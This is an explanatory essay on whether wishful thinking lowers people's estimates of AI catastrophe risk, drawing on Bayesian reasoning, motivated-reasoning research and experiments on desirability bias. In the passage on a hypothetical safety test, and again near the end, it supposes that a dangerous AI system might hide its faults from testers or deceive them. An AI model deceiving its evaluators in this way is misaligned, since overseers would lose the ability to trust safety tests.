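# Wishful thinking in people's estimates of AI catastrophe

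## What it means for a wish to lower a risk estimate

An AI catastrophe estimate, often called p(doom), is the probability a person assigns to artificial intelligence causing human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Psychologists use "wishful thinking" to mean judging an outcome more likely because one wants it, or less likely because one dreads it. Experimenters have studied it since the early 1950s, mostly with card draws. Whether it also lowers estimates of AI catastrophe is a newer question, and there is far less data on it.

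Suppose Ruth puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 20% in January and 12% in June, and by June she is sleeping better. What would have to be true for the drop to be wishful thinking?

To judge whether fear lowered Ruth's estimate, we can compare her with someone who also started at 20%, saw the same information between January and June, and did not care how things turned out. If that person would also have reached 12%, fear did not lower her estimate. If that person would have stayed at 20% or stopped at 16%, fear may account for the rest of the drop. Ruth's better sleep is little help here, because anyone who comes to think a disaster less likely will feel some relief, whether the news was good or she talked herself into it. The comparison is hard to make for human extinction because nearly everybody has a stake in it, which is one reason most of the experimental evidence concerns smaller outcomes.

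### Four terms that are easy to confuse

Optimism bias means expecting a better future than the facts warrant, whatever the cause. Ruth's 12% shows this bias if the facts available in June supported a higher estimate, even if her only mistake was misreading a paper.

Desirability bias is the technical name for wishful thinking. If Ruth's estimate shows this bias, her dread of catastrophe itself lowered it, but she need not end up too optimistic. If the facts supported 5%, a wish could lower her estimate from 20% to 12% and still leave her too pessimistic.

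Motivated reasoning is broader than wishful thinking. It means weighing evidence in a way that favors a conclusion one prefers, and that conclusion need not be about the future. For example, people who do badly on a test tend to rate the test as less valid. The preferred conclusion need not be comforting either. If Ruth's friends all take AI risk very seriously, she might weigh the evidence so that she can keep agreeing with them, and her estimate of the risk would go up.

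Selective updating means revising a belief more after good news than after equally strong bad news. It is a pattern across several revisions, so Ruth's single revision from 20% to 12% cannot show it. We would also need to see how she revises her estimate after bad news.

In *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, a review of psychology experiments, Krizan and Windschitl (2009) reserve "wishful thinking" for outcomes that the person does not expect to influence, such as the weather on a wedding day. This restriction matters for AI because people who help shape the outcome can reasonably count on their own efforts to bring about the good result, so their optimism involves effort and commitment as well as hope. Ruth's 12% could still be wishful thinking if she is a dentist, but if she works on making AI systems safe, her estimate may be low partly because she plans to help prevent a catastrophe.

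They also point out that forecasts, unlike most judgments people reach by reasoning, face a "moment of truth" when the forecaster learns what happened. That prospect can limit optimism, because people brace for disappointment and tend to think more critically about an event as it gets closer. An estimate of AI catastrophe risk has the form of a forecast, but its moment of truth has no date, and a catastrophe might leave no one alive to be embarrassed by a wrong estimate. The usual restraints on wishful forecasting may therefore be weak here. Nobody seems to have tested this inference, but it is a reason for caution in applying laboratory results to AI in either direction.

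### Why too much optimism does not prove a wish

Even if Ruth's 12% is too low, it does not follow that she believed what she wanted to believe, because, as Krizan and Windschitl argue, ordinary errors produce overoptimism too. People may underestimate their chance of catching a disease because nobody told them what makes a person vulnerable to it. A gambler may be too confident that the marble will land on his colour because he thinks the colour is "due", but he could make the same mistake about chance with a colour he hadn't bet on.

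In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023), who researches AI risk, describes an estimate of his own that he came to think was much too low. He had put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the systems did arrive (5 divided by 65). On reflection, he expected that he would be much more worried than that. He thinks the danger had stayed abstract to him. He accepted the argument, but at a gut level he still expected normal life. A wish may also have lowered his estimate, but his trouble picturing the danger is enough to explain it.

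A correlation between hopes and expectations is also weak evidence that hopes shape expectations. Supporters of a candidate or a team reliably give it better odds than its opponents do, but wishful thinking may not be the reason. What voters know about a candidate may lead them both to like the candidate and to expect a win, or they may warm to whoever they expect to win. Similarly, if a survey found that people who are enthusiastic about AI give lower catastrophe estimates, their enthusiasm might have lowered the estimates. But some of them might have spent years watching these systems fail in dull ways, and come to like them and think them harmless as a result. Others might have allowed themselves to be enthusiastic only after deciding that the danger was small.

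Statistical controls are of limited help because a researcher would have to control for both how much each person knows and what they know. Two equally well-informed people may have learned opposite things. Following the same people over time gives better evidence. In one such study of the 2008 American presidential election, by Krizan and other colleagues, preferences shaped later expectations more than expectations shaped later preferences, particularly among strong partisans. The cleanest method is to assign the wish at random, for example by paying some people if a given event happens and charging others. Krizan and Windschitl found only 30 experiments of that general kind for their 2007 meta-analysis. Experimenters cannot use payments to make people want or not want an AI catastrophe, so the evidence about AI will nearly always come from the weaker methods.

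### How much evidence a fall to 12% needs

If watching Ruth's mood does not settle the matter, one can look at her evidence instead. Bayes' rule gives the revision that a piece of evidence warrants. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing this evidence if catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of seeing it if not)

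The term in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Ruth's 20% is odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, and her 12% is odds of 0.12 / 0.88, or about 0.136. Dividing the new odds by the old gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.55. So whatever Ruth learned between January and June should have been about 1.8 times as likely if AI ends well as if it ends in catastrophe.

Modest evidence could lower someone's estimate of AI catastrophe from 20% to 12% without any wishful thinking. Suppose she is waiting for the result of a safety test on a new AI system, and she thinks such a system would pass 66% of the time if AI is going to end well and 36% of the time if it is not. If the system passes, her estimate falls to exactly 12% by Bayes' rule.

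The 36% is open to dispute. Someone who believes that a dangerous system would hide its faults from the testers will expect it to pass about as often as a safe one. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the same result should leave Ruth at about 20%. Her revision will look like wishful thinking to that person, though Ruth sees it as arithmetic. They disagree about what the test can detect, and either may be right, so a critic who accuses her of wishful thinking needs evidence about how she arrived at the 36%.

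### What she should have expected beforehand

There is a check that Ruth can run before any news arrives. Conservation of expected evidence is the rule that one's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold after the next evidence, weighting each by how likely it is. Textbooks know it as the law of total expectation, and it follows directly from the axioms of probability. With H for catastrophe and E for some piece of evidence:

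P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

Ruth's figures for the test imply that the system has a 60% chance of passing. A pass would lower her estimate from 20% to 12%, so a failure must raise it to 32% (0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 32 = 20). The entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* on LessWrong, a forum devoted to reasoning and AI, points out that the rule covers the size of a revision as well as its direction, so a small chance of strong evidence one way has to balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way.

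Suppose Ruth says before the test that a single failure wouldn't prove much and she would stay at 20%. The average of her future estimates is then 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 20 = 15.2, so her estimate today should be 15.2%. She breaks the rule by treating the test as able to reassure her but not to alarm her, which no consistent set of probabilities allows. This doesn't establish that a wish caused the error, since she may never have thought about failure. But the error can be found without knowing whether the catastrophe will happen, which makes the check valuable in a field where so little else can be checked.

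Under this rule, Ruth can still predict that her estimate will fall. Carlsmith calls the opposite view a common misconception and gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. That person is 99% sure of becoming more confident, but the rule holds because there is a 1% chance of a very large drop in confidence. In his second example, someone thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6, which did not yet exist in 2023, will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. Their present estimate should be 42%, and it will probably rise.

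The same logic applies to falling estimates. Ruth could be up to 91% sure that her estimate will drop to 12%, provided the remaining 9% is the chance of news that makes catastrophe certain. In more ordinary cases, Carlsmith thinks that people who believe an AI catastrophe is unlikely should generally expect to grow less worried over time, because evidence tends to move people towards the truth and they think the truth is "no catastrophe". He makes an exception for someone who sees a small risk that depends on a likely earlier step, such as the building of much more capable AI. That person may reasonably expect to become more worried when the step arrives, and relieved only afterwards. In either case, a single fall from 20% isn't suspicious, and even a run of small falls may be what Ruth should have predicted. She should worry if her past estimates left no possibility of a large rise. Finding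 out how often real forecasters' revisions pass that kind of test requires looking at whole series of estimates.

### What the number refers to

All this assumes that Ruth's 20% and 12% are answers to the same question, and they may not be. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One question was about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk, whose mean answer to nearly the same question was 50.5% before the talk. The audience had chosen to come, which probably accounts for a lot of the gap. But the organisers also added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" AI development, offered ranges instead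 of asking for a number, and asked more than two years later.

Extinction and disempowerment are also different outcomes. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of the 21 people who answered did not count disempowerment as doom. The sample is tiny, but it shows how Ruth could go from 20% to 12% without changing any belief about the world, if she meant "extinction or loss of control" in January and only "extinction" in June. A looser definition moves the number even further. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050.

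Even with the wording fixed, any estimate of the risk is imprecise. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and about 20% from Elon Musk, along with Yann LeCun's view that catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, whose own range is 10–20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

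*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides a total weight of one among evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. The probability of catastrophe is the weight for it divided by the sum of the weights for and against, so it doesn't show how much ignorance there is. Ruth's 20% could stand for 0.2 for, 0.8 against and no ignorance, or for 0.002 for, 0.008 against and 0.99 ignorance. In the second case, moving less than 0.01 from ignorance to evidence against would lower her estimate to 12%, so the same eight-point fall would take very little evidence, and presumably very little wishing. Lohn does not claim that his three numbers are easier to get right than a single probability, and he calls both "attempts to quantify the unknowable".

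Outcomes can't settle who was right either, as they can with weather forecasts. We can take all the days when a forecaster gave a 20% chance of rain and check whether it rained on about a fifth of them, but there is no comparable set of cases for AI catastrophe. Ruth put the chance of survival at 80% in January and 88% in June, so if the century ends without a catastrophe, that will favour her June estimate by a factor of only 1.1. If a catastrophe does happen, there may be nobody left to compare the estimates.

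### Cause and accuracy

Showing that a wish influenced Ruth's revision from 20% to 12% would not show that 12% is wrong. The chance of catastrophe depends on the machines and on what people do with them, not on whether she revised her estimate because she read test reports or because she could no longer stand lying awake. If January's 20% was itself a product of panic, a wish may have moved her closer to the truth. She could also reason from bad data, without any wish, and reach an estimate that is far off.

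Carlsmith warns against treating a later, more frightened self as better informed and a later, calmer self as biased. If meeting the new systems could have raised the estimate, it must also have been able to lower the estimate. He allows for exceptions. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will jump once she is on board, and she should ignore the jump. Ruth might know something similar about herself, for example that she always finds a reason to stop worrying after about five months.

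The cause still matters to anyone who hears her estimate. If a good test result lowered it, then her 12% is evidence about AI, and a friend who hasn't seen the result has some reason to lower their own estimate too. If sleeplessness lowered it, the friend has learned something about Ruth rather than about AI. The cause also affects what to expect from her later estimates, since one that fell from lack of sleep can fall again in December without any test result.

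## The view that people believe what eases their fear

Few people can believe something just because it would be pleasant. If dread lowered Ruth's estimate from 20% to 12%, it must have done so indirectly. Psychologists were slow to explain how, and critics in the 1970s took advantage of this to argue that every experiment on the subject could also be explained without wishful thinking. On their account, people drew comforting conclusions because those conclusions fitted what they already believed.

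*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) proposes that a person who wants to reach a conclusion still tries to be rational, by looking for a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. But her wish affects which memories come to mind and which rules of inference she thinks to apply. She feels objective because she doesn't notice that a different wish would have turned up different material. If she finds nothing to support the conclusion she wants, she accepts the bad news. Kunda writes that people believe what they want to "only to the extent that reason permits".

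A frightened Ruth might remember the technological scares that came to nothing and forget those that proved justified. She might also check an alarming paper for flaws more carefully than a reassuring one. She would not invent facts about AI, so everything she cites in defence of 12% could be true, and she could sincerely believe she had been fair.

The Kunda experiment that best supports this view used an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Heavy consumers may have already thought caffeine harmless, but that would not easily explain why men, who presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine, showed no such difference, or why women showed it only when the article described the risk as serious.

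Other evidence of the same kind is easier to explain without fear. In two studies that Kunda reviews, experimenters told some people that they had an enzyme deficiency, which did not exist. Those people rated the deficiency as less serious, and the test as less accurate, than people who were given a clean result. Fear could explain this, but so could their existing beliefs about their health. Most students think they are healthier than average, and someone who thinks so has an ordinary reason to doubt a surprising diagnosis.

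A study of AI estimates would have no unthreatened comparison group like the men in the caffeine experiment, because an article about human extinction describes a danger to everyone who reads it.

### What a comforting belief is worth

Kunda explains how a wish could change a belief, but not how large the change should be. Economists have tried to answer that by weighing the comfort a belief brings against the harm it does. In the usual economic theory, a belief is useful only as a guide to action, so a false one can only do harm. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, start from the observation that people's expectations also affect how they feel now. Someone who expects a disaster next year is already worse off today, whether or not the disaster comes.

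They then ask which beliefs would make a person's life go best, counting the waiting as well as the outcome. Their simplest case has two periods, with everything that matters happening in the second. Leaving out a discount factor, the person's well-being is

well-being = ½ × (how good she expects the future to be) + ½ × (how good it will be on average)

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, a rosier belief comforts a person, and it harms her only by leading her into worse decisions. A small bias does very little harm, because a plan that is slightly off is nearly as good as the best plan, while the comfort grows in step with the bias. So some optimism nearly always leaves her better off. Brunnermeier and Parker don't suppose that anyone works this out. They think of the process as hard-wired and unconscious, and they think people put more thought into reining in their optimism when they have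 more to lose.

Beliefs that ease fear can do harm. Brunnermeier and Parker mention a 1982 model by Akerlof and Dickens in which people choose an industry to work in. The workers foresee that they will later play down the hazards of the job to spare themselves fear, and that they may then fail to invest in safety equipment.

If Ruth is a dentist, though, she probably makes no decision that depends on whether the risk of AI catastrophe is 20% or 12%. The second half of the formula then doesn't change with her belief, and she would be best off believing that the risk was zero. Most people don't go that far, so something besides the risk of bad decisions must hold them back. Kunda would answer that Ruth needs to be able to justify her belief, and 0% is hard to justify.

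Economists can express the same idea as a mental cost that rises as a belief departs from the evidence. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues add this cost to Brunnermeier and Parker's trade-off in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), crediting the idea partly to a 2002 paper by Bénabou and Tirole. Bénabou and Tirole later reviewed this family of models in *Mindful Economics* (2016). In some of the models people value a belief about their own ability, but in the ones that matter for Ruth they value a belief about what is going to happen.

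### A simple model of dread

Suppose the evidence supports a probability p of catastrophe, and a person believes q. Let L be how bad the catastrophe would be for her, and a how strongly she feels future harms in advance, so that she suffers dread of aLq. Let c measure how costly it is for her to hold a belief that departs from the evidence, and let that cost be (c/2)(q − p)². She is best off with the q that makes the total as small as possible:

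total = aLq + (c/2)(q − p)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives aL + c(q − p) = 0, and so

q = p − aL/c

If the evidence supports 20% and aL/c is 8 points, the best belief is 12%, which was Ruth's estimate in June.

Lowering her estimate from 20% to 19% reduces her dread by 0.0008c and adds only 0.00005c of loss from inaccuracy, a sixteenth as much. Each further point reduces her dread by the same amount but adds more loss than the last. The step from 13% to 12% adds 0.00075c of loss, so it is still just worth taking. The step from 12% to 11% would add 0.00085c, which is more than the dread it would remove, so she stops at 12%.

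This is a simplification, and aL/c is 8 points only because that value reproduces Ruth's fall. Nobody can measure a, L and c for a real person. Dread may not rise in a straight line with probability, since for some people the step from 0% to 1% is probably the worst. In a draft of their paper, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2022) note that other economists use a curve, but that their own predictions require only that a worse outlook feels worse.

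A more awkward problem is that the formula describes where a belief settles, whereas what needs explaining is why Ruth's estimate fell. If dread was already affecting her belief in January, it would have lowered her 20% estimate too. To explain the fall, one has to suppose either that 20% was her first reading of the evidence, before wishful thinking affected it, or that her dread grew or her belief became easier to distort between January and June.

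The formula predicts more distortion when dread is greater. If Ruth feared the catastrophe twice as much, she would settle at 4%. It also predicts more distortion when c is smaller. Vague evidence lowers c because it lets her defend a lower figure and nobody can prove her wrong. If the evidence were clear enough to double c, she would settle at 16%.

Human extinction is about as large an L as anyone can name. Taken literally, the formula behind the first prediction gives a negative probability when L is large enough, which in practice would mean an estimate of zero. But many people who care about human survival give estimates far above zero. Either c is also very large for them, or distortion stops growing with dread at some point.

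### Shocks, losses and misread patterns

Engelmann and colleagues tested these predictions in five experiments with 1,714 participants. They made the same people afraid of different things in different blocks of trials, rather than comparing frightened people with calm ones.

In the first experiment, 60 people at the University of Amsterdam saw a striped patch for 0.15 seconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. Before each trial, the experimenters told them which tilt was dangerous. If the patch had that tilt, there was a one-in-three chance of an electric shock to the wrist during the next eight seconds; otherwise, there was no shock. The participants had set the strength of the shock themselves, at a level they rated 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain. Their answers had no effect on whether the shock came, but a correct answer could earn them money, so it made sense to report what they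 saw.

The measure of wishful thinking is the percentage of harmless patterns people identified correctly minus the percentage of dangerous ones. Someone with no bias scores 0, and someone who always answers "harmless" scores 100. The tilt that signaled danger kept changing, so a habit of seeing patches as leaning left would cancel out.

The other experiments took place online, with money in place of shocks:

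| Participants | Task | What was at stake | Accuracy on welcome patterns minus accuracy on unwelcome ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Tilt of one briefly shown patch | Electric shock | 4 points |
| 221 | Tilt of one briefly shown patch | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 17 points |
| 426 | Overall tilt of eight patches in a row | Losing £1 | 4 points |
| 407 | Whether most of 100 dots are blue or red | Losing £1 | 8.5 points |
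| 300 | Tilt of one patch | Losing £0.50 | 14 points |
| 300 | Tilt of one patch | Gaining £0.50 | −5 points |

Across the first four experiments, people identified 78.1% of harmless patterns and 69.8% of dangerous ones, a gap of 8.3 points. Guessing would have given them 50%, so the threat reduced their advantage over chance by almost a third. Engelmann and colleagues warn that these effect sizes depend heavily on the setting and probably don't predict the effect in any particular application.

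The resemblance to Ruth's eight points is a coincidence. A wish to see harmless patterns lowers accuracy on the dangerous ones and raises it on the harmless ones, so the gap between the two counts the bias twice. The gap also measures correct answers, not probabilities. The shock experiment did produce something closer to Ruth's estimate, because participants also stated how confident they were. On average they put the chance that they had just seen the dangerous pattern at 48.6%, when the true rate was 50%, so fear of a painful shock had lowered their average risk estimate by 1.4 points.

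The evidence gives little support to two more ordinary explanations for the misreadings. One is that participants believed, despite the instructions, that answering "harmless" would keep them safe. When Engelmann and colleagues asked them at the end of the loss experiments what had caused the losses, 81% answered correctly, and those people were about as biased as the rest (8.3 points against 9.7). The other is that fear made participants less accurate in general. They should then have done better on trials with no threat than on the average of the other trials, but in the dot experiment they did not, and in the comparable patch experiment they did only slightly better. A general loss of accuracy should also have mattered most when a dangerous pattern was easy to see, but the bias was largest when patterns were hard to see.

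### Vague evidence, money and the size of the loss

The prediction about vague evidence held in all four experiments. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 2.5 points for patches whose tilt was easy or moderately hard to judge, too small to rule out chance, and about 8 points for the hardest ones. This fits the formula, and it also fits Kunda's account, because people who had seen a pattern clearly could not justify calling it harmless.

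Paying people to be accurate reduced the distortion less than the formula implies. A larger prize raises the cost of a wrong belief, so it should raise c and shrink the distortion. Engelmann and colleagues offered prizes up to 200 times larger in some blocks than in others. People took longer over their answers and reported concentrating harder, but in the three experiments with patches they were just as biased. In the experiment with the widest gap between prizes, the bias was 16.6 points for the small prize and 17.0 for the large one. On the dangerous patterns, in trials with an £8 prize, the bias cost people an average of 87 pence, or about ten minutes' pay on the platform that recruited them.

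The dot task was different because effort could help. Participants had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. About 9% said they always counted, 38% sometimes and 53% never. Those who sometimes counted became less biased when the prize was larger. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time, against 73% for those who never did, and had little bias whatever the size of the prize. People chose whether to count, so some of this may reflect other differences between those who counted and those who didn't. Still, money seems to have helped only by getting people to look harder, in a task where looking harder could improve their answers.

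In 1990, Kunda worried that people with more to lose from a comforting error might just work harder to defend it, which nobody had seriously tested at the time. When this was later tested, larger prizes did not make the bias noticeably worse, at least for judgments that take a few seconds.

When the possible loss rose from £0.10 to £5, participants' agreement that they felt anxious rose from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, but the gap in accuracy grew by 2.7 points, which is within the range of chance. The university's press release, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Anxiety Drives Wishful Thinking to Risky Levels*, nevertheless claims that the study shows "unequivocally" that people become more likely to be overoptimistic as a situation causes more anxiety. The paper supports the weaker claim that people misread patterns when they had something to lose, with little sign that they misread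 them more when they had fifty times as much to lose.

Engelmann and colleagues respond with a revised model in which self-deception carries no penalty up to a certain point, set by the clarity of the evidence, and is impossible beyond it. This would explain why clearer patterns had more effect than larger prizes or larger losses. It also avoids the strange result about extinction, because however much dread Ruth felt, she could deceive herself only as far as the vagueness of her evidence allowed.

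Another experiment does find that people distort more when a belief means more to them, though the belief is about themselves. In *Motivated belief updating and rationalization of information*, participants took an IQ test and estimated their chance of being in the top half. Some then read an article arguing that IQ tests predict success, and others read one arguing that they don't. After that, everyone received two hints about their true rank. The people who had just read that IQ matters revised their estimates more after good hints than after bad ones, and the others did not. (Whether people show the same asymmetry when they learn about dangers is a separate dispute.)

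People who received more bad hints also said afterwards that the test mattered less to them and that they had not tried very hard. In terms of the formula, they lowered a rather than q. Ruth could likewise start sleeping better by making her peace with a 20% risk, without lowering her estimate.

### Who is prone to it, and when

Engelmann and colleagues gave each participant dozens of trials, so they could check whether the same people were biased throughout. In the online loss experiments, bias in one half of a person's trials correlated at about 0.5 with bias in the other half, which made it only slightly less stable than skill at the task. Most people were at least a little wishful, and some were biased the other way and saw danger too often. People who described themselves as expecting the worst tended to show less wishful thinking, though the link was clear only after the researchers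 excluded those who had found the instructions difficult.

More anxious people tended to be more wishful, but only weakly. The model allows a link in either direction. Anxious people should be more wishful if people differ mainly in how much they fear losses, but less wishful if people differ mainly in how good they are at fooling themselves, because the best self-deceivers should be the calmest.

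When people could win money instead of losing the same amount, wishful thinking unexpectedly disappeared and they became slightly pessimistic. They were 5 points better at recognising patterns that brought them nothing than patterns that won them money. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that some people hedged by reporting the disappointing pattern, which gave them a chance of the accuracy prize as consolation. People who called themselves risk-seeking, and so had less reason to hedge, showed little of this pessimism. Most earlier laboratory work on wishful thinking used winnings, which may be why its results were so mixed. If this difference between gains and losses holds elsewhere, dread of an AI catastrophe could distort people's estimates more than hope for the benefits of AI does.

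### From patterns to AI catastrophe

Under the model, AI catastrophe looks like an ideal subject for wishful thinking, because the outcome is terrible, the evidence is ambiguous, and a wrong estimate does the individual very little harm. Ruth won't lose 87 pence if her estimate is wrong, because no one will check it. If a government minister underestimates the risk, the consequences may be severe, but nearly all of them fall on other people.

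The ambiguity is probably the most important of the three, given how the experiments came out. Ruth's estimate fell to 12% after the safety test because she assumed, disputably, that a dangerous system would pass 36% of the time. If she had assumed 55%, the same result would have lowered her estimate only to about 17%. Wishful thinking could lower her estimate just by influencing her choice of that one number, even if she then applied Bayes' rule faultlessly.

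Whether more reading would protect Ruth from wishful thinking depends on whether AI risk is more like the dots or the briefly shown patches. Effort helps with some questions, such as whether, and how often, a given system has deceived its testers. The question of how a system far more capable than any existing one would behave is more like a patch that has left the screen, because thinking about it for longer doesn't make it clearer. On questions like that, thoughtful and well-paid experts may be no better protected than Ruth.

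However, the judgments in these experiments are very different from beliefs that people hold for years. Participants judged patterns that had right answers, and waited at most eight seconds to learn whether the harm would come. They couldn't look up arguments, talk to friends or do anything to prevent the loss. The bias is real over that short span, but it affects what people think they have just seen. Forming a view on AI involves memory, argument and other people's opinions, which give wishful thinking more ways to influence the result but also give others more chances to object.

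The experiments also don't show how repetition would affect the bias. In the shock experiment, the bias was more than twice as large in the first half as in the second, perhaps because people got used to the threat, though the difference could also be due to chance. In one of the loss experiments, the bias grew. Engelmann and colleagues would like future experiments to vary the length of the wait and give people a way to avert the harm. Both changes would make the experiments more like the situation people face with AI.

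The experiments come closest to testing a large shared danger with a question about climate change in the 2022 draft. People who misread patterns wishfully were neither more nor less worried about climate change than other people. This is weak evidence against the model, because the question measured worry rather than probability, and the evidence for climate change is much clearer than the evidence for AI catastrophe. It does suggest that a person's bias about a flashed pattern may not carry over to their view of climate change. In other experiments, a threat removed an optimistic bias instead of producing one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear always lowers estimates.

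## The view that wishes change guesses more than probabilities

Some psychologists who have looked for wishful thinking in the laboratory think it has very little effect on the probabilities people give. On their view, Ruth can badly want AI to turn out well and still judge the odds about as she would if she didn't care. But if somebody asked her what is going to happen, she would have to name one outcome, and she would lean towards the one she hoped for.

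The view depends on the difference between predictions and likelihood judgments. A prediction names one outcome, as in "it will rain". A likelihood judgment states how probable an outcome is, as in "there is a 40% chance of rain". Logically the two should agree, so a person who gives rain a 40% chance should predict a dry day. The sceptics' main evidence is that the two disagree when people care about the result.

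### The marked-card experiment

The classic test is a card game that Krizan and Windschitl's *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* traces to a 1951 study of children by Marks. Irwin repeated it with undergraduates in 1953. The experimenter tells the participant what share of a deck's cards are marked, from 10% to 90%. In some decks a marked card wins her a point, and in others it loses her one. She says whether she expects to draw a marked card, then draws. Her answer can't affect the draw, and the shares are the same in winning and losing decks. If she expects winning cards more often than losing ones, the most likely explanation is that she wants them.

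Irwin's students expected a marked card 61% of the time when it would win them a point and 48% of the time when it would lose them one. The effect on Marks's children was much larger. When only one card in ten was marked, almost half of them expected to draw a marked one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them one.

Rotter objected in 1954 that the participants had no reason to separate what they expected from what they hoped for, so they may have been stating their hopes. Later experimenters told people to be accurate, or paid them for accuracy, and most still found the effect.

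### What the pooled experiments found

Krizan and Windschitl searched for every experiment of this kind for their 2007 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results. Each study had to collect predictions, likelihood judgments or bets about a future outcome that participants had no real control over. The experimenters also had to vary how much participants wanted that outcome, so surveys showing that fans expect their own team to win did not count. Only 17 reports met these conditions.

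In games of chance, the odds that people would predict an outcome were 2.26 times as high when they wanted it as when they did not. So if 40% of people predicted a card that would lose them money, about 60% would predict the same card if it won them money. Krizan and Windschitl left Marks's study of children out of this figure because its result was so extreme. The effect was about as large in studies that rewarded or urged accuracy, though there were only five such studies. It tended to be strongest when exactly half the cards were marked, where both predictions are equally likely to be right and favouring the welcome one doesn't make people less accurate.

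When experimenters asked for a probability or a level of confidence instead, the effect disappeared. Across nine samples with 286 people, wanting an outcome raised its judged likelihood by 0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.11. Any average effect is therefore small, at least for cards, lights and coloured beads.

Bar-Hillel and Budescu had already reached a similar conclusion in a 1995 paper, *The elusive wishful thinking effect*. They asked people for the probability that a random draw from a visual display would produce a given colour, with money depending on the colour and a prize for the most accurate judge. Wanting a colour never raised the probability people gave it, and in two experiments it if anything lowered it. Another experiment offered some participants a ticket for a $75 lottery if the Dow Jones index moved by at least 20 points in a week, and others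 a ticket if it did not. This had no effect on the probabilities either, although participants' comments suggested that a $20 accuracy prize may have kept wishful thinking in check.

Judgments of contests fit the sceptics' view less well. Five samples with 409 people in total showed a small effect of 0.20 standard deviations, though results varied widely between studies. In two experiments by Price, people were randomly assigned to teams and then estimated the probability that each side's player would throw a dart closer to the bull's-eye. They rated their own side's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the opposing team did, so wishes seem to have changed the probabilities they stated.

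### When wanting something makes it seem less likely

In several studies, wanting an outcome made people less optimistic about it. Krizan and Windschitl paid people more if their teammate won a trivia contest, and asked how likely the teammate was to win each category. People were too optimistic about easy categories such as fast food and too pessimistic about hard ones such as baroque music. Wanting the teammate to win apparently made people think more about what the teammate knew and less about the rival, who would find baroque music just as hard. If dread of an AI catastrophe works the same way, it could make people think harder about whatever evidence they have, and raise the estimates of those whose evidence is alarming.

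The effect of wishes can also depend on whether people answer in numbers or words. In an experiment by Windschitl and Wells, people imagined rolling a die when a six would either win or lose them money. Their numerical estimates did not differ between the two cases, but when they answered in words, they called a six less likely if it would win them money. Krizan and Windschitl speculate that these people were bracing for disappointment.

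### Why guesses might be different

*The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) proposes an explanation called biased guessing, in which people assess the evidence realistically but guess in the direction they hope for when a prediction feels arbitrary. Someone who knows that four cards in ten are marked can still predict a marked card without feeling foolish, because one will turn up 40% of the time.

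There were three other explanations to rule out. An experimenter who knows which card a person wants might ask the question in a leading tone. A wish might distort how people see the evidence, so that four in ten looks like more than it is. Or people might see the evidence accurately but need less of it before they predict something they want.

In five experiments, Windschitl and colleagues varied the event and the type of answer. In the card game each deck held ten cards, between three and seven of them with a particular mark. A computer privately told the participant whether drawing that mark would win $1, lose $1 or do nothing, so the experimenter could not give it away. Each correct prediction earned 25 cents. The first three columns of figures show how often people chose the answer that carried the money, except in the last row, which shows the average likelihood they gave it:

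| Experiment and task | If it won $1 | If nothing was at stake | If it lost $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: name the card | 68.7% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| 2: name the card | 66.7% | 54.0% | 40.7% |
| 2: answer a trivia question | 57.9% | 54.0% | 52.3% |
| 3: answer a nearly impossible trivia question | 48.3% | 42.5% | 30.8% |
| 4: name a card already drawn | 72.3% | 48.2% | 37.7% |
| 4: rate the likelihood of a card already drawn | 52.8% | 50.2% | 47.8% |

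The trivia questions test whether wishes distort evidence. One asked whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise, and a participant might win a dollar if the correct answer was the whale. Half-remembered facts about whales are easier to distort than a count of marked cards, so if wishes distorted the evidence, or lowered the amount people needed, trivia should have shown at least as much bias as cards. The gap between the winning and losing conditions was 5.6 points for trivia, which could be chance, and 26 points for cards. According to Windschitl and colleagues, trivia showed less bias because a person who leans towards the lion would feel inconsistent if she answered "whale".

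The third experiment added questions that people had no basis for answering, such as whether Paris established its police force in 1676 or 1667. On these questions, the wish had a clear effect. This is consistent with biased guessing, although the difference in bias between the new questions and the easier ones was not statistically reliable.

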